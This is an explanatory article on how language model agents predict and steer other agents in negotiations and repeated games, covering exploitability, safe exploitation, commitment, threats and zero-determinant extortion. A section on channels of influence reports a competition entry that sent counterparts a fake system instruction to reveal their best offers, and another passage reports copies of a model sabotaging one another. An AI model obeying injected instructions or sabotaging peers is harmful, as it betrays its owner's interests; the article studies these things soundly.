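# How language model agents can steer other agents by modeling how they decide

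## What it means for one agent to steer another

A large language model is a program that reads text and writes a continuation of it. A language model agent combines such a model with software that lets it act, for instance by sending a message, searching a catalogue or making a payment. The agent's context is everything the model reads before it decides: its owner's instructions, messages from others, the offers so far and any memory it keeps of earlier dealings. Its scaffold is the prompts, code and fixed rules around the model. Agents increasingly deal with other agents. One agent may learn how another decides, then arrange offers, information or experience so that the other gives something up. This works if the agent can predict its counterpart, can act on the prediction, and ends up better off than it would have been without the prediction.

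The context of a shopping agent can be quite short. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave each buyer agent a product's features and retail price, a budget, instructions to get the lowest possible price and refuse anything over budget, and some rules of conduct, such as keeping the budget private where possible. The seller agent's instructions included the wholesale cost. Scaffolds vary more. In *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) collected 91 agents from a university competition held in December 2025. All ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash or Flash-Lite, but the students who built them used different prompts, control logic and fallback rules.

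Agents with the same model, context and scaffold behave very similarly. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents running the same model started a shared programming project at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. A buyer that has learned how one seller agent decides may therefore be able to predict many similar ones.

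Trade is the obvious place for agents with different owners to meet. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use agents to handle supplier deals, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). In *Agents*, Choudary (2026) describes new assistants that search for and evaluate products for shoppers, and expects them to deal directly with sellers' agents. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested a small market of this kind with real goods. Anthropic's model Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their answers became their agents' instructions. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, without human approval along the way.

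A company that runs every agent in a conversation can read and change every prompt, but it can't do this in a market where other organizations run some of the agents. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources warns of failures that arise between agents and that no single organization's controls can reach. A buyer's agent, for example, can't see the seller agent's underlying model, prompts, control logic or fallback rules, so it has only the seller's behavior to go on.

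### Policies, best responses and reservation values

Game theorists describe an agent by its policy, a possibly random rule that maps what the agent has seen to what it does. A policy need not involve reasoning. "Always play rock" is a policy, and so is a language model with a 2,000-word prompt. A best response to another agent's policy is a policy that earns the most on average against it. The best response to "always play rock" is "always play paper", which would lose to somebody who plays scissors.

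An agent's reservation value is the worst deal it should accept, because walking away is better than any worse deal. For a seller with no other customers, this is roughly its cost, and for a buyer, it is what the good is worth to the buyer. But Zhu and colleagues found that some buyer agents spent more than their budgets and some seller agents sold below wholesale cost, despite explicit instructions. How much an agent can lose therefore depends on its actual policy, and the owner's reservation value does not guarantee a limit.

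The steering agent tries to influence what another agent does. The target is the agent whose decisions the steering agent predicts or influences.

### A seller that always concedes

Suppose a selling agent has a good that cost it $4. Its policy is to ask $8, $7, $6, and $5 in four successive rounds and to accept any bid that meets its current ask. A buyer's agent values the good at $9.

| Round | Seller asks | Buyer gains if it buys now | Seller gains |
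|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8 | $1 | $4 |
| 2 | $7 | $2 | $3 |
| 3 | $6 | $3 | $2 |
| 4 | $5 | $4 | $1 |

A buyer that does not know the rule sees an ask of $8, which is less than $9, and pays it. A buyer that has learned the rule makes no bid for three rounds and then pays $5. The two sides together gain $5 either way, so the knowledge only moves $3 from the seller's owner to the buyer's.

The seller did not malfunction: its code did exactly what its owner wrote, it sold above cost, and the buyer told it nothing untrue. The trouble lies in a policy that pays the other side to wait. (Game theorists call the size of this weakness exploitability: how much a policy loses, compared with the safest one, to an opponent that best-responds to it.)

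Waiting is the best response only if the buyer loses little by it. Suppose another customer might take the good, so that it survives each round with probability δ. The buyer's expected gains from planning to buy in rounds one to four are then 1, 2δ, 3δ² and 4δ³ dollars. Waiting until round four is best only if δ is above 0.75. At δ = 0.7, the expected gains are $1.00, $1.40, $1.47 and $1.37, so the buyer should take the good in round three at $6. For goods that keep their value, *AAPPeC* (2015), a design for agents in online commerce, cites a 2008 proof by Bo and colleagues that "sit-and-wait" is the dominant strategy in bargaining where concessions depend on time.

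### Predicting, acting and gaining

The informed buyer predicted the seller's later asks, held back its bids because of that prediction, and paid less as a result. Any of these steps can fail while the others appear to work, so a single test cannot check all three.

A buyer might forecast the whole price schedule correctly and still bid $8 in round one. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, saw similar behavior in older models that played 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. Meta's LLAMA-2 70B Chat, a 2023 model, predicted the opponent's move 92% of the time but earned 0.86 points a round less than the best response would have. Random play falls short by 1 point. If the model had followed its own predictions, its shortfall would have been 0.12. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls this the knowing-doing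 gap.

Newer models have not obviously closed the gap between inferring what other agents believe and acting on it. *EnactToM* (2026) tested seven frontier models, including Gemini-Pro and OpenAI's o3, on tasks where success depends on what other agents believe. On the hard tasks, the models averaged 45% on direct questions about those beliefs, and all seven scored zero on a measure of repeatable task success. The tasks were for embodied agents, though, so some of the failures may come from the difficulty of carrying out a plan.

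In a simpler game, by contrast, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had more trouble inferring an opponent's belief from the history of play than using that belief to choose an action. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) separates the process into steps that lead from the history to a forecast, a best response, an action and a payoff. The game was repeated hide-and-seek with two hiding places, against programs whose beliefs and probabilities the experimenters knew exactly. GPT-5.4 chose the best action in 66.7% of 54 decisions when it relied on its own estimate of the opponent's belief, and 96.3% of the time when the experimenters supplied the true belief. An evaluation that reported only the final score would not have shown which step caused the trouble.

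Success does not prove that an agent predicted the other's choices, either. A buyer that waits until the last round out of habit also pays $5. In hide-and-seek, all probability estimates on the same side of one half lead to the same choice, so a player can do well with poor estimates. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, had o3 try to persuade a program that responded only to relevant facts. When o3 had to find out for itself what the program knew and valued, it did no better than chance. Yet it outperformed human persuaders when the targets were people, and the experiments give little reason to think it did so by modeling their minds.

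An agent can also predict another agent well, act on the prediction and gain nothing. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), seller agents learned a buyer's priorities and mostly accommodated them.

The gain from modeling a target should be measured against what the same agent would gain when facing the same target without the model. In the example, the informed buyer gains $4 and the uninformed one $1, so the model is worth $3. But a different buyer that knows nothing of the rule and bids $6 in every round gets the good in round three and gains $3, so learning the rule would add only $1. Comparing an informed agent with a different, more naive one will overstate what modeling does.

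It is also hard to tell why one language model gets better deals than another. In Project Deal, agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than agents on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and as buyers they paid $2.45 less. That is a real advantage in a market where the median price was $12. It could come from predicting the other side better, opening with higher asks, or doing better arithmetic, and the prices alone do not distinguish these.

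Cosentino and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison, in which the same models negotiated over a car with and without a ranked list of the other side's preferences. But adding text to the context might change a model's behavior regardless of the content. Xie and colleagues checked for this by giving GPT-5.4 shuffled beliefs in place of the true ones. True beliefs reduced its expected loss by about 0.30 points per decision relative to shuffled ones, in a game where each round scores plus or minus 1, which is decent evidence that the content mattered. A full accounting would also include what it takes for the steering agent to learn how the other agent decides. For example, a buyer has to sit through a negotiation without buying, or watch someone else do so, to learn that the asking price eventually falls to $5.

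### Channels of influence

The target's policy maps what it has seen to what it does. Another agent can therefore steer the target by changing what it sees or, if the target learns, by changing the policy itself.

An agent can steer another most directly through the timing and size of its offers. The waiting buyer uses only timing. A buyer facing a seller that matches concessions could use size instead, making a small concession early to get more in return.

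An agent can also steer another by choosing what information to disclose. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper et al., 2025) tests this with a game in which a persuader tries to influence a target's choice among three proposals. The target lacks four facts about the proposals. It picks the persuader's favorite if it learns only two particular facts, but picks something else if it learns all four. The paper uses "planning theory of mind" to mean the skill this game tests, which is planning how to change another agent's behavior using a causal model of its beliefs and wants.

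An agent can steer another by changing how it words a message, even when the offer stays the same. This wouldn't work on our conceding seller, because its rule doesn't respond to tone. It can work on a language model, which reads the words around a number as well as the number itself. In the negotiation competition that MIT Sloan describes, one successful entry, "Therapist 2.0", had instructions to build rapport above all else and then use what it had learned from listening to get as much value as it could.

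The slowest channel is experience. Suppose the seller adjusts its schedule each week according to what sold. If a regular customer never bids before round four, the seller may learn that asking $8 does not work and start opening lower. The customer runs the risk that the seller learns to stop conceding instead. Influencing what another agent learns, and not only its next move, is called opponent shaping. *SOM* (2026) lists one opponent-shaping method, M-FOS, among the established ways to exploit an opponent, though most of that work predates language model agents.

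### Mutual gains, deception and prompt injection

The target of steering doesn't have to lose. If the buyer in the example valued the good at $6.50 and didn't know the rule, it would see an ask of $8 and leave, and both sides would get nothing. If it knew the rule, it would wait and pay $5, gaining $1.50 while the seller gained $1. "Therapist 2.0" likewise did well at both creating value for its counterparts and claiming value for itself. Foresight may also help agents stop fighting. When Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, the copies began sabotaging one another. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Anthropic suspects that its models' results differ partly because some foresee how the other copies will react and some don't.

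Steering also differs from deception, though the two can overlap. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing a person's belief or behavior. It defines manipulation as persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy, and deception as the special case of deliberately causing false beliefs. The waiting buyer causes no false belief, because it says nothing. The three-proposal game is harder to classify, because its rules bar false statements, yet the persuader wins only if the target never hears the remaining facts. Whether that counts as manipulation depends on how much openness the target was entitled to, and professional negotiators would probably disagree about that.

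Prompt injection puts text into an agent's context that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. Another entry in the same competition, "Inject+Voss", sent its counterparts a fake system instruction to list three offers, from opening to best and final, and told them it would not see the answers. This bypasses the target's bargaining policy, whereas the waiting buyer leaves the seller following its own rule exactly. Injection is easy to combine with this second kind of steering, because a counterpart's "best and final" offer is close to its reservation value, which is useful to a steering agent.

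However, they call for different defenses. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (Nguyen, Wang and Bras, 2026) describes a broker that buys haulage from carriers. A fixed formula sets its prices, and a language model at most puts them into words. The formula never processes the text of a carrier's messages, so an injected instruction cannot affect the price. But the broker raises its offers as the rounds go by, much as the conceding seller lowers its price, so a carrier can still wait for a better offer. In simulations the broker kept 81% of the available price range against carriers that conceded steadily, and 67% against carriers that barely moved until after the seventh of ten rounds. The carriers followed scripts and had no model of the broker, so the difference shows that a steering agent could exploit the broker's concessions, but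 not that any agent had learned to do so.

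## Which fixed policies can be exploited

Exploitability depends only on the policy and the game, so an agent's owner can in principle calculate it before the agent faces an opponent. The calculation is easy in small games.

### The safest policy in a zero-sum game

In a two-player zero-sum game, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Write u(σ, τ) for what a player earns on average when it uses policy σ and its opponent uses policy τ. An opponent that best-responds to σ also does it as much damage as possible, so σ guarantees the minimum of u(σ, τ) over every possible τ. The maximin policy is the one with the highest guarantee, and game theorists call that guarantee the value of the game:

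v = max over σ of [ min over τ of u(σ, τ) ]

By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, the opponent has a policy that holds the player to exactly v, so v is the most that anyone can be sure of. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, define the exploitability of σ as the gap between this value and what σ itself guarantees:

ex(σ) = v − min over τ of u(σ, τ)

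In rock-paper-scissors with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, v is 0. Suppose a target plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against constant paper, it loses half the rounds, ties a quarter and wins a quarter, averaging −0.25 a round. It averages 0 against constant rock and 0.25 against constant scissors. Paper is therefore the worst case, and the target's exploitability is 0.25. The uniform policy, which plays each move a third of the time, averages 0 against every opponent, so its exploitability is 0, but it also gains nothing on average from a predictable opponent, such as one that always plays rock.

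An opponent usually has to estimate the target's frequencies by counting. In an example from *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023), a player sees 25 rocks, 60 papers and 15 scissors in 100 rounds and concludes that it should play scissors more often. If the frequencies hold, always playing scissors earns an average of 0.35 a round. But a target that cycles through rock, paper and scissors in a fixed order produces the same counts as the uniform policy, and anyone who notices the cycle can win every round.

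Nobody can fully calculate the exploitability of an agent that reads free text, because the minimum would range over every message that another agent might send. Testing the agent against particular opponents gives only a lower bound, because an untested opponent might exploit it more.

### The risk of exploiting a model

Always playing paper is the best response to the target that favors rock, and it earns an average of 0.25 points a round. But it loses one point every round against an opponent that always plays scissors. An agent that exploits its model of a target risks losing points if the model is wrong or the target changes.

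Johanson and colleagues measured this risk in two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. They recorded up to five million hands played by each of seven poker programs, modeled each program from the frequencies of its actions, and computed an approximate best response to each model. Then they played every response against all seven programs and a near-equilibrium program, whose policy is close to maximin. The responses beat the programs they were built for, often by a lot, and mostly lost to the others. All six responses built for other programs lost to a program called A60, even though A60 was so weak that a best-responding opponent could win more from it than from a player who folded every hand.

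They then computed a more cautious counter-policy, which they call a restricted Nash response, by solving a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability p and can otherwise play any strategy. At p = 0 the solution is a maximin policy, and at p = 1 it is a best response to the model. The table compares three policies, with winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand. A80 is another weak program.

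| Policy | Against A60 | Against A80 | Average over all eight opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to A60 | +2170 | −701 | −142 |
| Restricted response to A60 | +582 | −22 | +78 |
| Near-equilibrium policy | +93 | +41 | +56 |

The restricted response gave up most of the winnings from A60 and in return became fairly safe. Specializing still lowered its results against the other seven: it averaged about +7 against them, while the near-equilibrium policy averaged about +51.

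In rock-paper-scissors, if the model is the target that plays rock half the time, the restricted response depends on p. It is the uniform policy if p is below 2/3 and constant paper if p is above 8/9. In between, it plays paper two thirds of the time and rock one third, because rock protects it against scissors, which beats paper. This policy earns about 0.17 a round from the target, two thirds of what constant paper earns, and loses at most 0.33. An agent could also earn 0.17 by playing constant paper in two thirds of the rounds and the uniform policy in the rest, but it would then lose 0.67 a round to an opponent that always plays scissors.

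Restricted responses also transferred better between similar programs. Two of the seven, S1239 and S1399, differed only in how long the same solver had run. Against S1239, the best response to S1399 won 75 a hand, while the best response to S1239 itself won 106. The restricted versions won 105 and 111. This suggests that weaknesses learned from one agent might be used against its near-copies, though poker programs from one solver may resemble each other more than two language model agents do.

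Ganzfried and Sandholm studied whether a player can exploit an opponent without risking the value of the game. They first conjectured that this was impossible, then disproved the conjecture in 2015, according to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023). The exploiter starts with a budget of zero and plays a maximin policy. Some mistakes lower the opponent's expected payoff even against that policy. Ganzfried and Sandholm call these mistakes gifts, and the exploiter adds their expected value to its budget. It may then use any policy whose exploitability is no greater than the budget. Because it risks only what it has gained from gifts, its expected total never falls below the value of the game.

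In rock-paper-scissors, the target can't give any gifts, because every move earns 0 against the uniform policy. The exploiter's budget therefore stays at zero, and it can never safely switch to paper, even if the target clearly favors rock. If the game had a fourth move that lost to the other three, a target that played it once would give away a point. The exploiter could then risk that point by playing paper with certainty for one round.

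All of this assumes that the exploiter knows a maximin policy, which is infeasible to compute in very large games. Jeary and Turrini therefore measure the budget from the worst case of the agent's starting policy. This gives a weaker guarantee, but one that the agent can compute.

An opponent can also fake a weakness. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, tested this in Leduc hold'em, a poker game small enough for a computer to solve. Their agent estimates the opponent's biases, computes a restricted response and checks how much that response could lose before playing it. If the possible loss exceeds a cap of 0.15 chips a hand, the agent tries a more cautious version. One opponent played with a strong bias until the agent began to exploit it, then switched to the best response. The agent lost an average of 1.25 chips a hand without the cap and 0.009 with it. Another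 opponent computed a new best response every time the agent changed its policy, and won 1.79 chips a hand against the uncapped version. The capped version's expected loss never exceeded about 0.06 chips on any hand.

A capped agent can still make much of the gain that a full best response would. With a perfect model of an opponent that called too often, a response at p = 0.5 captured 46% of the best response's gain and was 6% as exploitable. Li and Huang also tried playing a full best response in half the hands and an equilibrium policy in the rest. This mix earned about as much as their capped agent but could lose up to 2.04 chips a hand.

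Finding the weaknesses was harder. When an opponent's mistakes were small and spread over many decisions, the agent had to play many hands before it could be confident of any of them. It found something to exploit in one of 12 such opponents after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. Few negotiations last that long, so an agent would probably have to pool evidence across many similar counterparts to get this kind of guarantee.

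### Committing first

In poker, a best-responding opponent maximizes its own winnings by minimizing the target's, but trade is not zero-sum. A seller that maximizes its own profit has no reason to hurt the buyer beyond that, and it must leave the buyer some reason to buy. A maximin policy can therefore be far too cautious, since a buyer can avoid any loss by refusing every deal. Damer and Gini's *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* lets an agent choose how to balance relying on a prediction against keeping a worst-case guarantee. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) adapts the restricted response by assuming that each opponent behaves as modeled with some probability and best-responds otherwise.

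The game of Chicken shows a weakness that does not occur in zero-sum games. Two drivers head toward each other, and each can swerve or drive straight. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the driver choosing the row.

| | Other swerves | Other drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Drive straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

The best response to a driver who will swerve is to drive straight, and the best response to a driver who will drive straight is to swerve. Now suppose that one driver can commit to driving straight, by throwing the steering wheel out of the window where the other can see it. A driver that always best-responds will swerve and earn 1, and the committed driver will earn 4. The most that a player can earn by committing first, when the other side best-responds, is its Stackelberg value:

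V = max over σ of u(σ, the other side's best response to σ)

In this game V is 4, while the safest policy guarantees only 1. Anyone who can commit first can therefore steer an agent that always best-responds. The target is right to prefer 1 to 0 when it chooses, but it loses because the other driver knew in advance that it would reason this way. The steering agent only needs to know that the target best-responds and roughly what it wants.

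To work, a commitment has to be visible and hard to undo. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* uses the example of Cortez, who cut off his own army's retreat. An owner can easily make a software agent's commitment hard to undo by writing a price floor into its scaffold, where a buyer's arguments can't change it. Suppose the owner of the conceding seller replaced its schedule with a fixed price of $8.90. A buyer that values the good at $9 and knows about the change gains $0.10 by paying and nothing by waiting, so it pays, and the seller gains $4.90. The buyer's owner could likewise commit to a fixed bid of $4.10, but if both owners commit, there is no sale.

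Making the commitment visible is harder because the buyer can't read the seller's scaffold. A new fixed price looks at first like the opening ask of a seller that will concede later. A buyer used to the old schedule of concessions would wait, and the seller would gain nothing from the commitment until the buyer learned that waiting no longer lowers the price.

The steering agent also has to know what the target wants. Suppose half of the buyers value the good at $9 and half at $6.50. A fixed price just under $9 earns the seller almost $5 half the time, and a price just under $6.50 earns it almost $2.50 every time, so both average about $2.50. A seller that could tell the buyers apart would average about $3.75. It might try to learn which buyers are which over repeated sales, but then a $9 buyer has a reason to act like a $6.50 one. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran,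 Collina and Schneider, 2025) studies the general problem, in which a player commits to a whole learning algorithm and an opponent with unknown payoffs best-responds to it. The paper cites a proof that in some games no equilibrium gives the learner the average it would earn by committing optimally against each type of opponent.

An agent's learning algorithm also affects whether opponents can manipulate it. A learner has low regret if it does nearly as well as its best single action would have done. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) notes that opponents can manipulate many such learners, but that low swap regret, a stricter standard, protects against this.

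### Ignoring threats

If yielding encourages opponents to commit to driving straight, an agent might do better by refusing to yield. When a driver always drives straight, an opponent that knows this will swerve, because swerving earns it 1 and committing to drive straight earns it 0. The driver that refuses to yield then earns 4, but only because it committed first, and two such drivers will crash.

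The argument for refusal is stronger for threats in the ordinary sense, where the steering agent threatens to leave the target worse off than if the two had never dealt with each other on the matter. Suppose a supplier's agent demands an extra $2 and threatens otherwise to cancel an agreed delivery. Canceling would cost the buyer $5 and the supplier $1. A buyer that always pays such demands gives every supplier a reason to make them, and loses $2 each time. If suppliers know that the buyer never pays, a supplier that thinks ahead won't make the demand, because it would gain nothing and would lose $1 if it canceled.

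Some suppliers will cancel anyway, perhaps because they wrote the threat into their scaffold before they knew anything about this buyer, or because they misjudged the buyer as one that pays. If c is the share of such suppliers, refusing costs the buyer 5c dollars on average, compared with $2 for paying, so refusing is better only if c is below 0.4. If the threatened loss were $50 instead of $5, c would have to be below 0.04. An agent that ignores threats therefore needs to be fairly sure that the other side can see its policy and will respond to it. If the policy is only a rule in the agent's private prompt, it won't deter anyone until the agent has acted on it.

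Refusing a demand can save a buyer money in the long run. A buyer that refuses and suffers the cancellation loses $3 more than if it had paid. But if suppliers learn of the refusal and this prevents two later demands for $2 each, the buyer comes out $1 ahead. This works only if suppliers can recognize the buyer and keep records of what it did.

Refusal can also go too far when an agent treats an ordinary offer as a threat. A seller that will not go below $8 is offering a deal worth $1 to a buyer that values the good at $9, and the buyer loses that dollar by refusing. The buyer might still refuse in the hope of a better price, but this is a bargaining tactic rather than a defense against threats. *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2021) proposes something between refusing and yielding. Its algorithm adapts to several classes of opponent,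 but switches to a policy that enforces a fair outcome when it finds evidence of exploitation. This aims to remove the opponent's incentive to exploit it.

### Extortion in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. When the same players meet many times, each can reward or punish the other's earlier choices. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) found simple policies that force the other player to accept an unfair share, which most researchers had for decades assumed was impossible.

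The extorter's policy looks only at the last round. It has four probabilities of cooperating next: p₁ if both players cooperated, p₂ if only the extorter cooperated, p₃ if only the target did, and p₄ if both defected. Let v₁ to v₄ be the shares of rounds in which these four outcomes occur over a long game. The extorter's overall rate of cooperation settles down, so its average change from one round to the next must be zero. After mutual cooperation, for example, the extorter has just cooperated and will do so again with probability p₁, an expected change of p₁ − 1. Adding up the four cases gives

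v₁(p₁ − 1) + v₂(p₂ − 1) + v₃p₃ + v₄p₄ = 0

This holds whatever the target does, because the target influences the four shares but only the extorter sets their multipliers. To make its gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 three times the target's, the extorter makes each multiplier proportional to its own gain in the corresponding outcome minus three times the target's. Press and Dyson's example uses 1/26 as the constant of proportionality, and any positive constant up to 1/13 keeps the probabilities between 0 and 1.

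| Last round | Extorter's gain minus 3 × target's gain | Extorter cooperates next with probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 − 6 = −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | −1 − 12 = −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only the target cooperated | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |

Put these into the equation and the sum becomes a statement about the two players' average payoffs, s for the extorter and t for the target:

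s − 1 = 3(t − 1)

Press and Dyson derived the same relation by setting a determinant to zero, so game theorists call these zero-determinant strategies. The 3 is the extortion factor.

If the target always cooperates, the extorter cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds and defects in the other 4. The target then averages 21/11, or about 1.91, points per round, and the extorter averages 41/11, or about 3.73. Mutual cooperation would have given each 3.

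Accepting this is still the target's best response. Under the enforced relation, each point the target adds to its own average adds three to the extorter's, and the target's average is highest when it always cooperates. If it always defects instead, both average 1 a round, which is 2.73 less for the extorter and 0.91 less for the target. A target that cares only about its own score gains nothing from the extorter's loss. Press and Dyson prove that a target that remembers a thousand rounds can do no better against this policy than one that remembers a single round.

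The extorter can ask for more, but then the target has less reason to cooperate.

| Extortion factor | Extorter's average | Target's average if it always cooperates | Target's gain over always defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 1.31 | 0.31 |
| No limit | 4.33 | 1.00 | 0 |

At a factor of 1, the family includes tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

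The extorter never has to predict a particular target. As Press and Dyson point out, it can fix its policy and stop watching, provided that the target adjusts its play to raise its own score. In their simulations, targets that improved in small steps always ended up cooperating fully, though Press and Dyson did not prove that this must happen. A target that understands the situation can accept or refuse, like the buyer facing a canceled delivery. If it refuses for ten rounds, it loses about 9 points. If the extorter notices and lowers its factor to 1, the target then earns 1.09 more per round than it would have by accepting, and makes up the loss in nine rounds. If the extorter keeps its policy fixed, the target never gets those points back.

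People also give in to extortion, at least from a machine. In the laboratory experiments in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, volunteers played against extortionate and generous programs. After some learning, they cooperated about equally often with both. When the game was long enough and the players knew they faced a computer, the extortionate programs earned more than the generous ones, and over half of the extortionate programs averaged more than mutual cooperation would have earned. This fits the lunch argument, since there is little point in punishing a program you expect not to change.

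Two extorters do badly against each other. Each enforces its own relation, so with a factor of 3 on both sides, s − 1 = 3(t − 1) and t − 1 = 3(s − 1), and the only solution is that both earn 1. This happens because neither player ever cooperates again after mutual defection, as the last row of the policy table shows. With the probabilities above, two extorters that start by cooperating will take about seven rounds on average to reach mutual defection. Tit for tat also holds an extorter to an average of 1, because it forces the two players' averages to be equal, and the extorter's relation allows that only when both are 1.

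Shulman (2012), in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, complained about the hype and misinterpretation that followed Press and Dyson's paper. The word "dominate" in that paper's title is easily misread as "earn the most". An extorter never earns less than its partner, but in a market full of tit-for-tat players it earns 1 a round while they earn 3 from each other. *Outlearning extortioners* describes "unbending" strategies, which resist extortion and can lead both players toward fairness, but only if the extorter is still adjusting its demands.

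Extortion also isn't the best policy against a target that always cooperates. A player that always defects scores 5 points a round against that target, 1.27 more than an extorter does. Extortion suits a target that adjusts its play to raise its own score. An agent that can tell the two kinds of target apart will score higher than one that extorts everybody.

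## Predicting how an unfamiliar agent will decide

Johanson and colleagues recorded up to five million hands from each poker program before they tried to exploit it. A buyer's agent may have dealt with a supplier's agent only a few times, and it can't read the other agent's prompt or code. To predict much from so few interactions, it has to assume that the supplier's agent resembles agents somebody has observed before.

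### Updating over a list of types

The classical method begins with a list of types. Each type is a complete policy, which gives a probability for every action the target might take next after any history. The modeling agent assigns each type a starting probability. Whenever the target acts, the agent multiplies each type's probability by the chance of that action under that type, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. This is Bayes' rule:

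P(type | history) ∝ P(type) × the product, over past rounds, of P(action taken | type, history so far)

Suppose a buyer's agent faces an unfamiliar seller that, in each round, either lowers its asking price or holds it. The agent lists three types of seller.

| Type | Chance it lowers its price after the buyer raises its bid | Chance it lowers its price otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Conceder | 0.9 | 0.9 |
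| Firm | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Matcher | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The buyer starts with a probability of one third for each type. It makes no bids and sees the price fall twice. The chance of two drops is 0.9² = 0.81 for a conceder and 0.1² = 0.01 for each of the other two types. Dividing by the sum, 0.83, gives a 98% probability that the seller is a conceder and about 1% for each alternative. The buyer should therefore expect a third drop with 88% probability.

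The method is fast because most of the modeling is done in advance, when the types are created. An expert can write them by hand, or a program can extract them from records of other agents, according to the survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017). Extending a 1993 result of Kalai and Lehrer, Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy proved in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) that the agent's predictions eventually become accurate if the true type is on the list with a starting probability above zero and the target keeps that type. They also ran simulations of 78 small games with ten types on the list. The agent often identified the true type within three to five rounds, and usually within 20. Its starting probabilities could still affect its payoffs much later, because they changed its first few moves and the other player adapted to those.

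### When the target's type is not on the list

Now suppose that the seller lowers its price exactly twice in every negotiation and then holds. After the two drops, the buyer is again 98% sure that it faces a conceder, and it waits for a third drop that doesn't come. After two holds, the chance of the whole sequence is 0.9² × 0.1² = 0.0081 under each of the three types, so the buyer is back to its starting belief of one third for each, even though the seller is perfectly predictable.

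Those beliefs can't show that the list is wrong, because they compare the listed types only with each other and sum to one however badly all of them fit. The numbers before rescaling do suggest that the list may be wrong. Each listed type had a 0.81% chance of producing all four moves, while a seller that flipped a coin each round would have produced them 6.25% of the time. Albrecht and colleagues designed a statistical test with a similar aim. It simulates what a hypothesized type would have done at each point in the history and compares this with what the target did. If the difference is too large, the agent can reject the type and switch to a safer policy, such as maximin.

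Without such a check, an agent with a wrong list of types can keep failing forever. In one example, an agent has to choose the same action as a target that alternates between left and right. The only type on the agent's list alternates in the opposite order, so the agent picks the wrong side every time and always expects the next attempt to succeed.

One fix is to make the types adjustable. *Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters* (2019) keeps a finite list of types but gives each one continuous parameters, which the agent estimates during play. A conceder with an adjustable stopping price would have covered the seller that quits after two drops. Another fix, from *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (2015), is to add a type that learns. It starts out empty and predicts that the target will do what it did before in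 similar situations.

However, learning a policy from scratch takes much more data. If the target's choice depends on the last ten things it saw, and each could take three values, the agent has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 situations to learn about. If the agent assumes only some of those ten things matter, it learns faster but may miss what the target is responding to. The problem is worse when the target is a language model agent, because it responds to free text and nobody can list all the prompts and fallback rules its owner might have used.

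### Predicting 91 agents from a few games each

In May 2026, Shapira and colleagues tried replacing the list of types with a large table of decisions by other agents. They used two games. In the bargaining game, two agents divide a sum such as $10,000. They take turns proposing a split and attach a message to each proposal. Delay usually makes each player's share worth less. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, $5,000 agreed in round three is worth $4,050. In the negotiation game, a buyer and a seller haggle over the price of one good, often without knowing what it is worth to the other side, and either can leave without a deal and get nothing.

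The table came from more than 60,000 games played under identical prompts by 13 models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The targets were the 91 student-built agents from the December 2025 competition. The source agents differed only in their underlying model, while the targets shared a model family and differed in their scaffolds, so the predictor was tested on a kind of variation missing from its table. The 91 agents came from 34 teams, and each revised version counted as a new agent, so they were not all independent.

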